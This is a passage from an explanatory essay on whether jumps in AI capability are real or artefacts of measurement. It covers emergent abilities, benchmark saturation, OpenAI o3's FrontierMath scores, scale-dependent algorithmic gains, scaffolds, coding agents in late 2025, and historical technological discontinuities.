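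The scoring rule also cannot explain gains that come from a new technique. Wei and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained models to write out their intermediate results before answering. On eight-digit addition, this helped only models with at least about 40 million parameters. On mathematical word problems, prompting a model to reason step by step beat asking for the answer directly only at around 100 billion parameters. A model above the minimum size improves as soon as somebody tries the technique, with the same network and the same scoring rule. This is a real gain in capability, although it was available before anyone tried the technique.

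### Abilities that stay abrupt on a graded score

Harsh scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found some that persisted on a graded scale. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared each model's loss with its scores on 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and math word problems in both languages), models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed.

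Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams on graded scales. The probability that models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the loss was about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but this was misleading because a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. On a four-option question, a model with no information about the answer averages 1.02 (lower is better) if it puts 70% on an option picked at random and 10% on each of the others, but gets 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. Smooth progress on a Brier score, including LaMDA's, may partly reflect such a drop in confidence.

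Du and colleagues found that scores began to improve suddenly at a threshold, then rose gradually as the loss fell further. A forecaster who watched only MMLU would have had no warning that progress was about to begin, but plenty of time to follow it afterwards. A loss of 2.2 also can't serve as a general warning sign, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens.

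Chance also affects whether a model learns a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models in groups of hundreds. Within each group, the models differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. The models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, separating models that had learned to handle longer numbers from those that hadn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

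Developers of large models can rarely afford more than one training run at each size. Suppose the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size will see failure and then, at some size, success, and may well conclude that the ability needs a model of exactly that size. Another developer using the same method could, by chance, see the jump one or two sizes earlier. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a graded loss, so each jump was real for the model concerned, even though the chance of success changed smoothly.

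They found similar clusters on MMLU by resetting the final layers of one of Alibaba's small Qwen language models and retraining 80 copies. When exam questions made up 5% of the training text, most copies scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. Much of the difference between the groups came from whether a copy had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer at all.

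In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for when such a skill appears. They used the Pythia models, a public set of language models with snapshots saved throughout training, and took ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers it had already seen once. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very small, then rose sharply between consecutive snapshots, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Larger models tended to make this jump earlier.

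The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of the 16 most relevant components from the snapshot after the jump into the one before it, and recovered most of the ability. Probability is a graded measure, so the scoring rule can't have created this jump. But each of these skills is tiny, and if a model learns thousands of them at different times, its average loss can still fall smoothly.

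A related effect, which researchers call grokking, occurs when a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then suddenly gets the new ones right after much more training. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed one such network, which they had trained to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Measurements of the network's internals showed that a general method for adding had developed steadily while the score on new sums stayed poor. The score rose sharply only as training removed the memorised answers.

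*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. According to the review, researchers do not yet know how to tell which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in the underlying mechanism.

### Can anyone predict an emergent ability?

If an ability depends on parts that form earlier, researchers who know those parts can watch for them and anticipate the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, a model's ability to detect that a sequence has occurred before and continue it the same way. Induction relies on a component that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their seed and recorded when this component formed. The models formed it in almost the same order as they acquired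 induction (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The component appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of training.

Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction. In ten runs where induction was blocked, the component formed anyway and gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

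This is good evidence that abilities that appear abruptly can have gradual, or at least earlier, causes. The method is less useful for the largest models because it requires knowing in advance which ability to look for and what its parts are. Nobody has a list of parts for skills such as finding security flaws or proving theorems, so forecasters have to rely on test scores, with whatever distortions the tests introduce.

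### Tests that are first too hard and then too easy

Every test has a floor, where systems score no better than chance, and a ceiling, where they get almost everything right. Suppose the best model gains a steady 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On a test with the difficulty and slope that Epoch AI estimates for ARC-AGI, the index's formula gives these scores:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
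|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 115 | 130 | 145 | 160 | 175 |
| Expected score | 0% | 4% | 48% | 96% | 100% |

The score rises by 100 points in four years, with 92 of those points gained in the middle two. Someone who followed only this test might report that AI was hopeless at the task in year 2, had made a breakthrough by year 3 and had stopped improving by year 5. On a test with WeirdML's gentler slope, the score would take about 3.7 years to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of 1.4.

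Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release. Test-writers then move to a harder test, on which the best systems score close to zero, and the cycle repeats. A reader who follows the news from one benchmark to the next sees a series of jumps, where a single test covering a wide range of difficulty would have shown a gradual rise.

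Scores climb even more steeply when many of a test's questions are similarly hard. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, which discusses OpenAI's scores, suggests that a good share of FrontierMath's problems turned out to be unexpectedly easy for AI. If 30% of a test's questions are about equally hard, a model that gets just past that level gains up to 30 points at once. It may then gain very little until it reaches the next cluster. A rise from 30% to 60% could therefore reflect a small advance or a huge one, and people who can't see the questions can't tell which.

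### Too few models and changing conditions

A curve also looks jumpier when it has few points. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The first two increases in size were about fourfold and fivefold, and the last was 26-fold. Much of the apparent leap at the end of such a series comes from having no models between the last two sizes. By contrast, Du and colleagues scored snapshots taken throughout training, so they could separate the flat part of the curve from the gradual rise after it.

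Outsiders can't do the same with commercial models, which they usually see only at release. They often don't know the inputs either. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public records on 62 systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 models with downloadable weights had a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate. When a closed model does surprisingly well, the public often can't check whether its developer spent more on training. METR's measurements also made up 73% of the results Costa collected, so a quirk in METR's tasks would affect most of this record.

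Differences in elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, can exaggerate the progress between models by years. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI agent can fix real faults in software. For January 2026, it forecast 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with better scaffolds built by other groups. In its forecast, the simple scaffold reached 90% about two years after the better ones. If a tester used the simple scaffold for last year's model and a better one for this year's, the change of scaffold alone could add up to two years of apparent progress.

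Scores can also rise because testers revise the questions. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes repairs to a test of AI agents on office work. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, though the model hadn't changed. Testers can easily measure such a rise by running the same model on both versions, but it will look like progress on a chart that joins old scores to new ones.

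A revision can also stretch the scale, which is harder to notice. Costa compared seven systems on the old and new versions of METR's time horizon and found that each doubling on the old version was about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A horizon that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, so a chart that switched versions halfway would show progress speeding up. With only seven systems, the true figure could be between 1.02 and 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

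### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Several of these problems occurred together in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. OpenAI reported a score of 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had scored above about 2%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying that o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computing power on each problem.

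OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested it within days. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the released model scored about 10%. This was consistent with the lower of the two scores in OpenAI's announcement, which Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI noted were at most 10% and at least 25%. He said nobody outside OpenAI knew the conditions behind the higher score, but he suspected a mixture of extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and taking the most common of many answers. A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's run and 11% in Epoch AI's.

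Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the differences. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more inference compute, and it tested its models on 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. There was also a dispute about OpenAI's access to the benchmark, which it had paid for. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set held back for independent testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on this material. None of this is evidence that OpenAI did, but its access gave outsiders another reason to wait for Epoch AI's result.

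In percentage points, the rise shrinks from 23 (2% to 25%) to 8 (2% to 10%), so about a third of it remains. But going from 2% to 10% may be harder than going from 10% to 18%. The ECI's formula uses the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is −3.9 at 2%, −2.2 at 10% and −1.1 at 25%. On that scale, the rise shrinks from 2.8 to 1.7, so about 60% of it remains. By either measure, o3 was a clear advance on its predecessors under ordinary conditions, but the December headline made the advance look considerably larger than it was.

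The missing 15 points may have been real. If OpenAI's system solved a quarter of the problems at great expense, it had that capability under those conditions, and the result was a sign of what might soon become affordable. The mistake was to compare its score with the ordinary scores of other models as if only the model had changed.

Comparisons with later FrontierMath scores need similar care. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the amount of text a model could process on each problem tenfold because models kept running out, then reran only a selection of recent strong models. In June 2026, it published a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Any difference between o3's 25% and a score from late 2026 could therefore partly reflect the larger text limit and the changed questions.

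### What combined scales repair

Combined scales such as the ECI are best at correcting for floors and ceilings, because they can include easy tests that separate weak models and hard tests that separate strong ones. When scores on a test rise steeply with ability, the index accounts for that slope, so an ordinary gain no longer looks like a breakthrough. An odd cluster of questions on one benchmark also has less effect when a model has results on several others.

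But errors in the scores carry over into the index. Suppose a developer's special run raises a model's score from 10% to 25% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI. Taken alone, that result would raise the model's estimated capability by about five points, or four months of progress at 15 points a year. Other benchmarks would reduce the error, unless the developer had used special conditions for those too. As one remedy, Costa points to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has combined test results into a single scale while holding the scaffold and the token budget fixed and measuring the cost. Even this method provides no data for the months between releases.

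Better testing also can't give capability a natural unit. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 100, 110, 120 and 130, which looks like steady progress. Relabelling those scores as 100, 105, 115 and 130 keeps the models in the same order but makes progress appear to accelerate. The spacing between ECI scores depends on which curve is assumed.

Even if that assumption were right, equal steps in the odds of answering test questions correctly wouldn't necessarily matter equally in practice. For a system that sets drug doses, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy could matter more than all its earlier progress. For a system that searches for mathematical proofs, going from no successes to one in a hundred attempts could matter most, because a computer can check which attempts succeeded.

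Claims about order and dates are more reliable than claims about the size of a jump. If another developer takes eight months to match the leading model's score under the same conditions, the gap is still eight months when the scores are rescaled without changing their order. But this gap measures a lead over rivals, and a whole field can improve suddenly without any developer gaining a lead.

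## How do architecture, compute and tools raise one another's value?

Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. A network design that halves the compute needed for any result saves more money for a developer with a larger budget, though the factor of two is the same for everyone. Complementarity is stronger when the factor itself grows with the budget, for example if a design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small run and 200 in a large one. Small experiments are then a poor guide to the results of large ones.

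### Designs that gain with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where this reduction came from. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute C and the new one gets the same result with C/f, the gain is f.

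Their first experiment used a small transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The modern method of encoding each word's position in the text cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers, cut it by a factor of 1.67, and better placement of the steps that keep those numbers in a manageable range cut it by a factor of 1.87. Other changes made almost no difference.

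Multiplying the gains from tests that remove one part at a time gave too high a total. Four changes whose separate gains multiply to 3.55× were together worth 1.33×, or 2.7× by another measure. An old part does more harm in a system built around newer ones, so these tests overstate what each newer part added. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. So even within the architecture, each part is worth most when used with the others.

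All the tested changes, including the switch to the transformer, together came to only 7.9× at this scale. Adding other studies' estimates for better data and other improvements brought the total to about 76×, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

The second experiment looked for gains that grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers, transformers with the four changes reversed, and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. An LSTM, the usual design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. For each family, they fitted the best loss at each level of compute with a curve:

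L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss for any model, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for the older transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones.

The small difference between the exponents, 0.067 and 0.093, matters more as compute grows. To reach the same loss as a modern transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Within the experiments, it grew from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77×.

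A second gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute better between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Using a formula they derived, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from the newer advice at 1.2× for a training run of 10^20 operations, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18× at 10^24.

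Their estimate for the compute levels of 2023 breaks down as follows:

| Source of gain | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are shares of the logarithm. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

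The size of these gains is much less certain than their direction. The estimate for 2023 assumes that the curves hold at tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest runs. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, though the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total throughout that range. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned transformers.

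Gundlach and colleagues did not test training text, which may matter more than they acknowledge. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 operations. Better data gave a 12.0× gain and better recipes a 3.7× gain. The two gains were largely independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Data and design are therefore not strong complements, at least in small models.

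But Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable. Larger training runs are more prone to numerical instability and running out of memory. Extra chips may be useless until somebody fixes such a problem, and then they provide their full value. A test that compares designs at a size where both already work can't measure this benefit.

### How a small run hides a large gain

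Suppose a new design saves about 10% of the compute in a run of 10^16 operations, and its advantage grows with scale as fast as the transformer's did:

| Training compute (operations) | 10^15 | 10^16 | 10^18 | 10^20 | 10^22 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage over the old design | 0.45× | 1.1× | 6.6× | 39× | 230× | 1,400× |

A student who tried the design at 10^15 operations would conclude it was worse than the old one. At 10^16, the saving is small enough to attribute to luck or better tuning. A company that first tried it at 10^22 would think it had made a breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues similarly warn that researchers may overlook an important improvement until they have committed substantial compute to it.

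The jump in this example comes from adopting the design late. If developers had switched at 10^16, they would have gained 10% at first and the rest gradually as their budgets grew. The transformer arrived when its advantage was already large. Gundlach and colleagues quote a 2.83-fold yearly pace for algorithmic progress, so a 77× gain is worth about four years. The older study put the gain at only about sevenfold, or nearly two years. Either estimate makes it a big step for AI, but well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

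After the switch, growth in compute can look like a series of new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues consider a single transformer design that developers train with more compute each year. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year even though the design never changes, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a constant 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the same study to estimate that, if training compute had stayed at 10^18 operations from 2017 to 2025, algorithms would have improved 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold.

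### What a scaffold adds

A model has to produce more text to use a scaffold's tools, keep notes and make repeated attempts, and producing that text takes more inference compute. A scaffold therefore usually turns extra inference compute into better results.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to express such additions as equivalent training compute. For example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools were worth more than 20×. Here are some of their other estimates:

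| Addition | Tested on | Equivalent increase in training compute | Compute per use, compared with the bare model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools | Facts and arithmetic | over 20× | 1× |
| Reasoning step by step | Several tests | over 9× | 10× |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematical word problems | over 26× | 200× |
| An agent that tests and revises its own programs | Programming | over 10× | about 80× |

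Teaching a model to use such an addition typically took less than 1% of its original training compute. By the rough estimate given earlier, effective compute grew about 25-fold a year up to late 2025, so a 26× gain equals about a year of progress, but only on the kind of problem tested. The translation tool that came with the same calculator and search engine didn't significantly improve the model's translations.

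Inference compute can also substitute for training compute. DeepMind's AlphaCode solved more programming problems with about 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem than with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger version took roughly 100 times as much compute to train.

These figures are probably too high for tools in general. Davidson and colleagues took them from the papers that introduced each technique, and the researchers who wrote those papers had reason to choose flattering tests. When Davidson's team estimated the value of step-by-step reasoning from newer models, it found smaller gains. In some cases the comparison is meaningless, because a model without tools can't browse the web however much compute is used to train it.

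More recent measurements suggest that elaborate scaffolds add little to a simple one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents with METR's own scaffolds. METR ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of samples. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's Triframe, a more complicated scaffold than ReAct, in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

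Older models seem to have been a little more sensitive to the testing software. When METR moved its tests to new software, GPT-4o's time horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). On the larger set of tasks, though, these two OpenAI models and a third model scored almost the same with the old and new software.

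These findings are consistent with those of Davidson and colleagues, who mostly compared a model that had a tool or technique with one that had none. ReAct already lets a model act and see the results, which probably provides most of the benefit. Developers have since trained models to plan and check their work, so a scaffold that prompts them to do so adds less. The agent also works alone in METR's tasks, whereas programmers usually check in on Claude Code and Codex while the tools are running.

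### Why a weak model can't use a good tool

Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often gain more from such additions, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools at all. Retries show why a slightly better model can get so much more from the same tool. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a tool reliably recognises a correct answer, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

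1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time on each attempt and one that succeeds 1% of the time would both score close to zero on a test that allows one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, the first solves 10% of problems and the second solves 63%.

Repairs can create an even sharper threshold. Suppose a model writes a program with ten faults, and each round of testing and editing either removes one fault or adds one:

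| Chance that a round removes a fault | 40% | 45% | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever removing all ten | 2% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds needed | usually never finishes | usually never finishes | 100 | 50 |

Raising the model's success rate from 45% to 55% makes both the testing tool and inference compute far more valuable. Below 50%, the program tends to get worse the longer the model works on it, so both are mostly wasted, whereas above 50% the model will eventually finish if given enough rounds. The threshold would be less sharp in practice because real faults vary in difficulty.

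The same applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer reinforces whatever worked. Forethought points out that this requires the model to succeed often enough to begin with. If a developer allows 100 attempts per problem, the model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will solve about one problem in ten at least once, and the better model will solve nearly two in three. More pretraining compute can thus make a later stage of training worthwhile. Forethought thinks this stage probably gains strongly with scale, but knows of no conclusive evidence.

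### The coding agents of December 2025

At the start of 2026, many programmers reported that AI coding agents had suddenly begun to work. The best-known account came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who once led Tesla's AI work. In October 2025, he said of AI agents that "they just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In November, he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but by December agents wrote about 80% of it. In February, the programmer Simon Willison quoted him as saying that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (Willison, 2026). Karpathy suggested that the models had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" (*Karpathy on Claude Code*).

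Other accounts describe more gradual progress. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a programmer reports noticing one big improvement in the summer of 2025 and another in December and January. Agents helped with about 20% of the programmer's coding effort in August and about 60% by early 2026.

The tool itself was not new in December. METR had tried Claude Code in April with the model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had seen no major improvement over its own scaffolds. Training on coding tasks had also continued through the year. Becker notes that AI companies concentrate this kind of training on software engineering and AI research, and that tasks a computer can check automatically are the easiest to build it from. Each new model brought some of this work to users, and METR's original set of tasks shows how far the models had come:

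| METR added the result | Model | Time horizon at 50% success (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28–94 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 94 | 48–165 |
| 6 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 138 | 68–281 |
| 30 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 59–252 |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 81–411 |
| 19 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110–1,268 |

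From the first row to the last, the horizon doubled every 109 days, the same as METR's average for models released since the start of 2024. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the November model, an "on-trend improvement". Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a few days later, had a horizon about 1.7 times as long, a gain that would have taken about eleven weeks at the usual pace. On METR's revised tasks, however, the horizon grew by only half between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, slower than the trend.

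METR's figures therefore show no clear break, but they could have missed one. The interval for Opus 4.5 is wide enough to include a horizon of 20 hours. In a reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a defender of the measure conceded that it had too few long tasks. Karpathy also praised the models' quality and tenacity, which automatic scoring of self-contained tasks may not fully capture.

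### Was it a reliability threshold?

If agents had become dependable, their horizon at 80% success should have risen. It didn't. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives METR's figure of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, against 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The improvement was in longer tasks. Putting both horizons into METR's curve gives these success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours |
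|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 81% | 57% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 63% | 43% |

The two models were about equal on half-hour tasks, but on tasks that take a working day, the success rate rose by 13 percentage points. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve was as steep as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, the model succeeded on only about 15% of these longer tasks in April.

A break-even point could turn this into a sudden change in how people work. A programmer who needs a 35% success rate to save time would lose time by giving day-long tasks to the November model but save time with Opus 4.5. Automatic tests lower the success rate programmers need, so a model can be worth using on long tasks well before it is dependable. This fits Karpathy's remark that agents could now "power through large and long tasks".

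But a single threshold only partly explains why progress looked sudden. The same programmer would have found agents worth using for shorter tasks earlier in the year. Higher reliability on short tasks came later, with Opus 4.6 in February. Its horizon at 80% success was about an hour, which Todd judged to be on trend or slightly below it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026).

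The timing of people's attention probably explains some of the rest. Opus 4.5 came out shortly before the end-of-year holidays, when many programmers had time to experiment. Somebody who had given up on agents in April and tried again in December would have found a horizon five times as long and experienced eight months of steady progress as a single jump. Karpathy made a similar point in a 2026 talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He said many people had experienced AI the previous year "as a ChatGPT-adjacent thing" and needed to look again.

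Karpathy was already using agents for a fifth of his coding in November, so neglect can't explain his change. Willison describes one developer, apparently Shopify's chief executive Tobias Lütke, whose code contributions were sparse through the summer and autumn, picked up in December and stayed high through February, so the change was more than a holiday experiment. No study has separated the effect of the new model from the effect of trying it. Judging by METR's original tasks, the model's early arrival accounts for perhaps two or three months of progress, so a programmer who felt that a year's progress had arrived overnight was probably also catching up on earlier gains.

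### Did agents make programmers faster?

People's sense that AI makes them faster is weak evidence that it does. In early 2025, METR measured the effect directly by paying experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly deciding, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. For the returning developers, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it in the first study and 82 in the second. But both new intervals include zero, running from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9%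 slower for the new ones. The results also combine work from before and after December, so they can't show whether the improvement was sudden.

METR considers its new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where it would have helped most. Some developers declined to take part. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

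The developers' reluctance to work the old way is a sign of how far their habits had changed. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people another reason to refuse the slower method.

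## Were earlier breakthroughs prepared in advance?

It is hard to say how sudden the arrival of coding agents in December 2025 was, because the data covers only a few months around it. Older breakthroughs have longer records before and after, so they are a better test of whether apparent jumps come from gradual improvements.

People who say that a breakthrough had been coming for years may mean that its components already existed, that some measure of progress was already rising towards the new level, or that informed people expected it. These are not always true of the same breakthrough.

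The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, brought a sudden jump in crossing speed but built on existing technology. Aeroplanes had existed for sixteen years, and the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the crossing, so some people clearly thought it could be done. Ocean liners held the previous speed record and had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The aeroplane was about four times as fast as the best of them, which AI Impacts counts as a 351-year discontinuity.

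*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how gradual improvement produced the jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it could have flown the 1,600 miles across the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners' progress in speed. Aeroplanes then became faster without affecting the record, because none could fly far enough. When one finally could, the record rose all at once to reflect sixteen years of gains in speed. A chart of how far aeroplanes could fly would have given a good deal of warning of this jump, unlike a chart of crossing speeds.

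### How often does progress jump?

AI Impacts collected 21 case studies covering 38 trends. It found ten events that each caused a robust discontinuity in at least one trend, equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such discontinuity. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

The figures overstate how often technology jumps in general, because the team searched for likely examples of jumps, such as the cotton gin, and offered a bounty for other people's suggestions. AI Impacts therefore treats its 32% as a loose upper bound.

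In 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, which wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After reading about each one, he judged that progress had jumped in 19, might have in 13 and probably hadn't in 18. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' strict standard. He therefore put the chance that a technology ever has such a jump at 4 in 50, which he rounded to 10%. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies and found large, clear jumps in three, so his guess is plausible. But Sempere relied on quick judgements, and he suspected that his own interest in jumps had led him to see too many.

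Despite their different methods, both studies imply that a given technology has about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump in any one year. For AI, Sempere raised his lifetime estimate from 10% to 30%, though he said he hadn't done so in a principled way. These rates apply to jumps worth a century or more of progress, so we can't use them to estimate the chance of the much smaller jumps that people usually argue about in AI.

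The way one draws the earlier trend matters here too. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship that Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts compared it with the Royal Navy's largest ships, for which it had a long record. If their size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early, since a fivefold increase takes that long at 0.4% a year. But the navy's ships had been growing at an ever faster rate, which fits a hyperbola better:

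size = A / (T − t)

Here t is the year, A is a constant, and T is the year in which the curve goes to infinity. For these ships, T falls in the late 1860s. If 15 years remain before T, the curve will reach five times its present height in 12 years, when only 3 years remain. Grace reports that the *Great Eastern* was only about 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. No ship, however big, could have been much further ahead, because the curve predicts ships of unlimited size soon afterwards.

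Measured against the hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was hardly a jump at all, but that isn't a good reason to call the ship unsurprising. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years, so the curve was a bad forecast despite fitting the past well. The ship also ran at a loss for years, which suggests that Brunel had built far beyond what the market wanted.

### What the clearest jumps had in common

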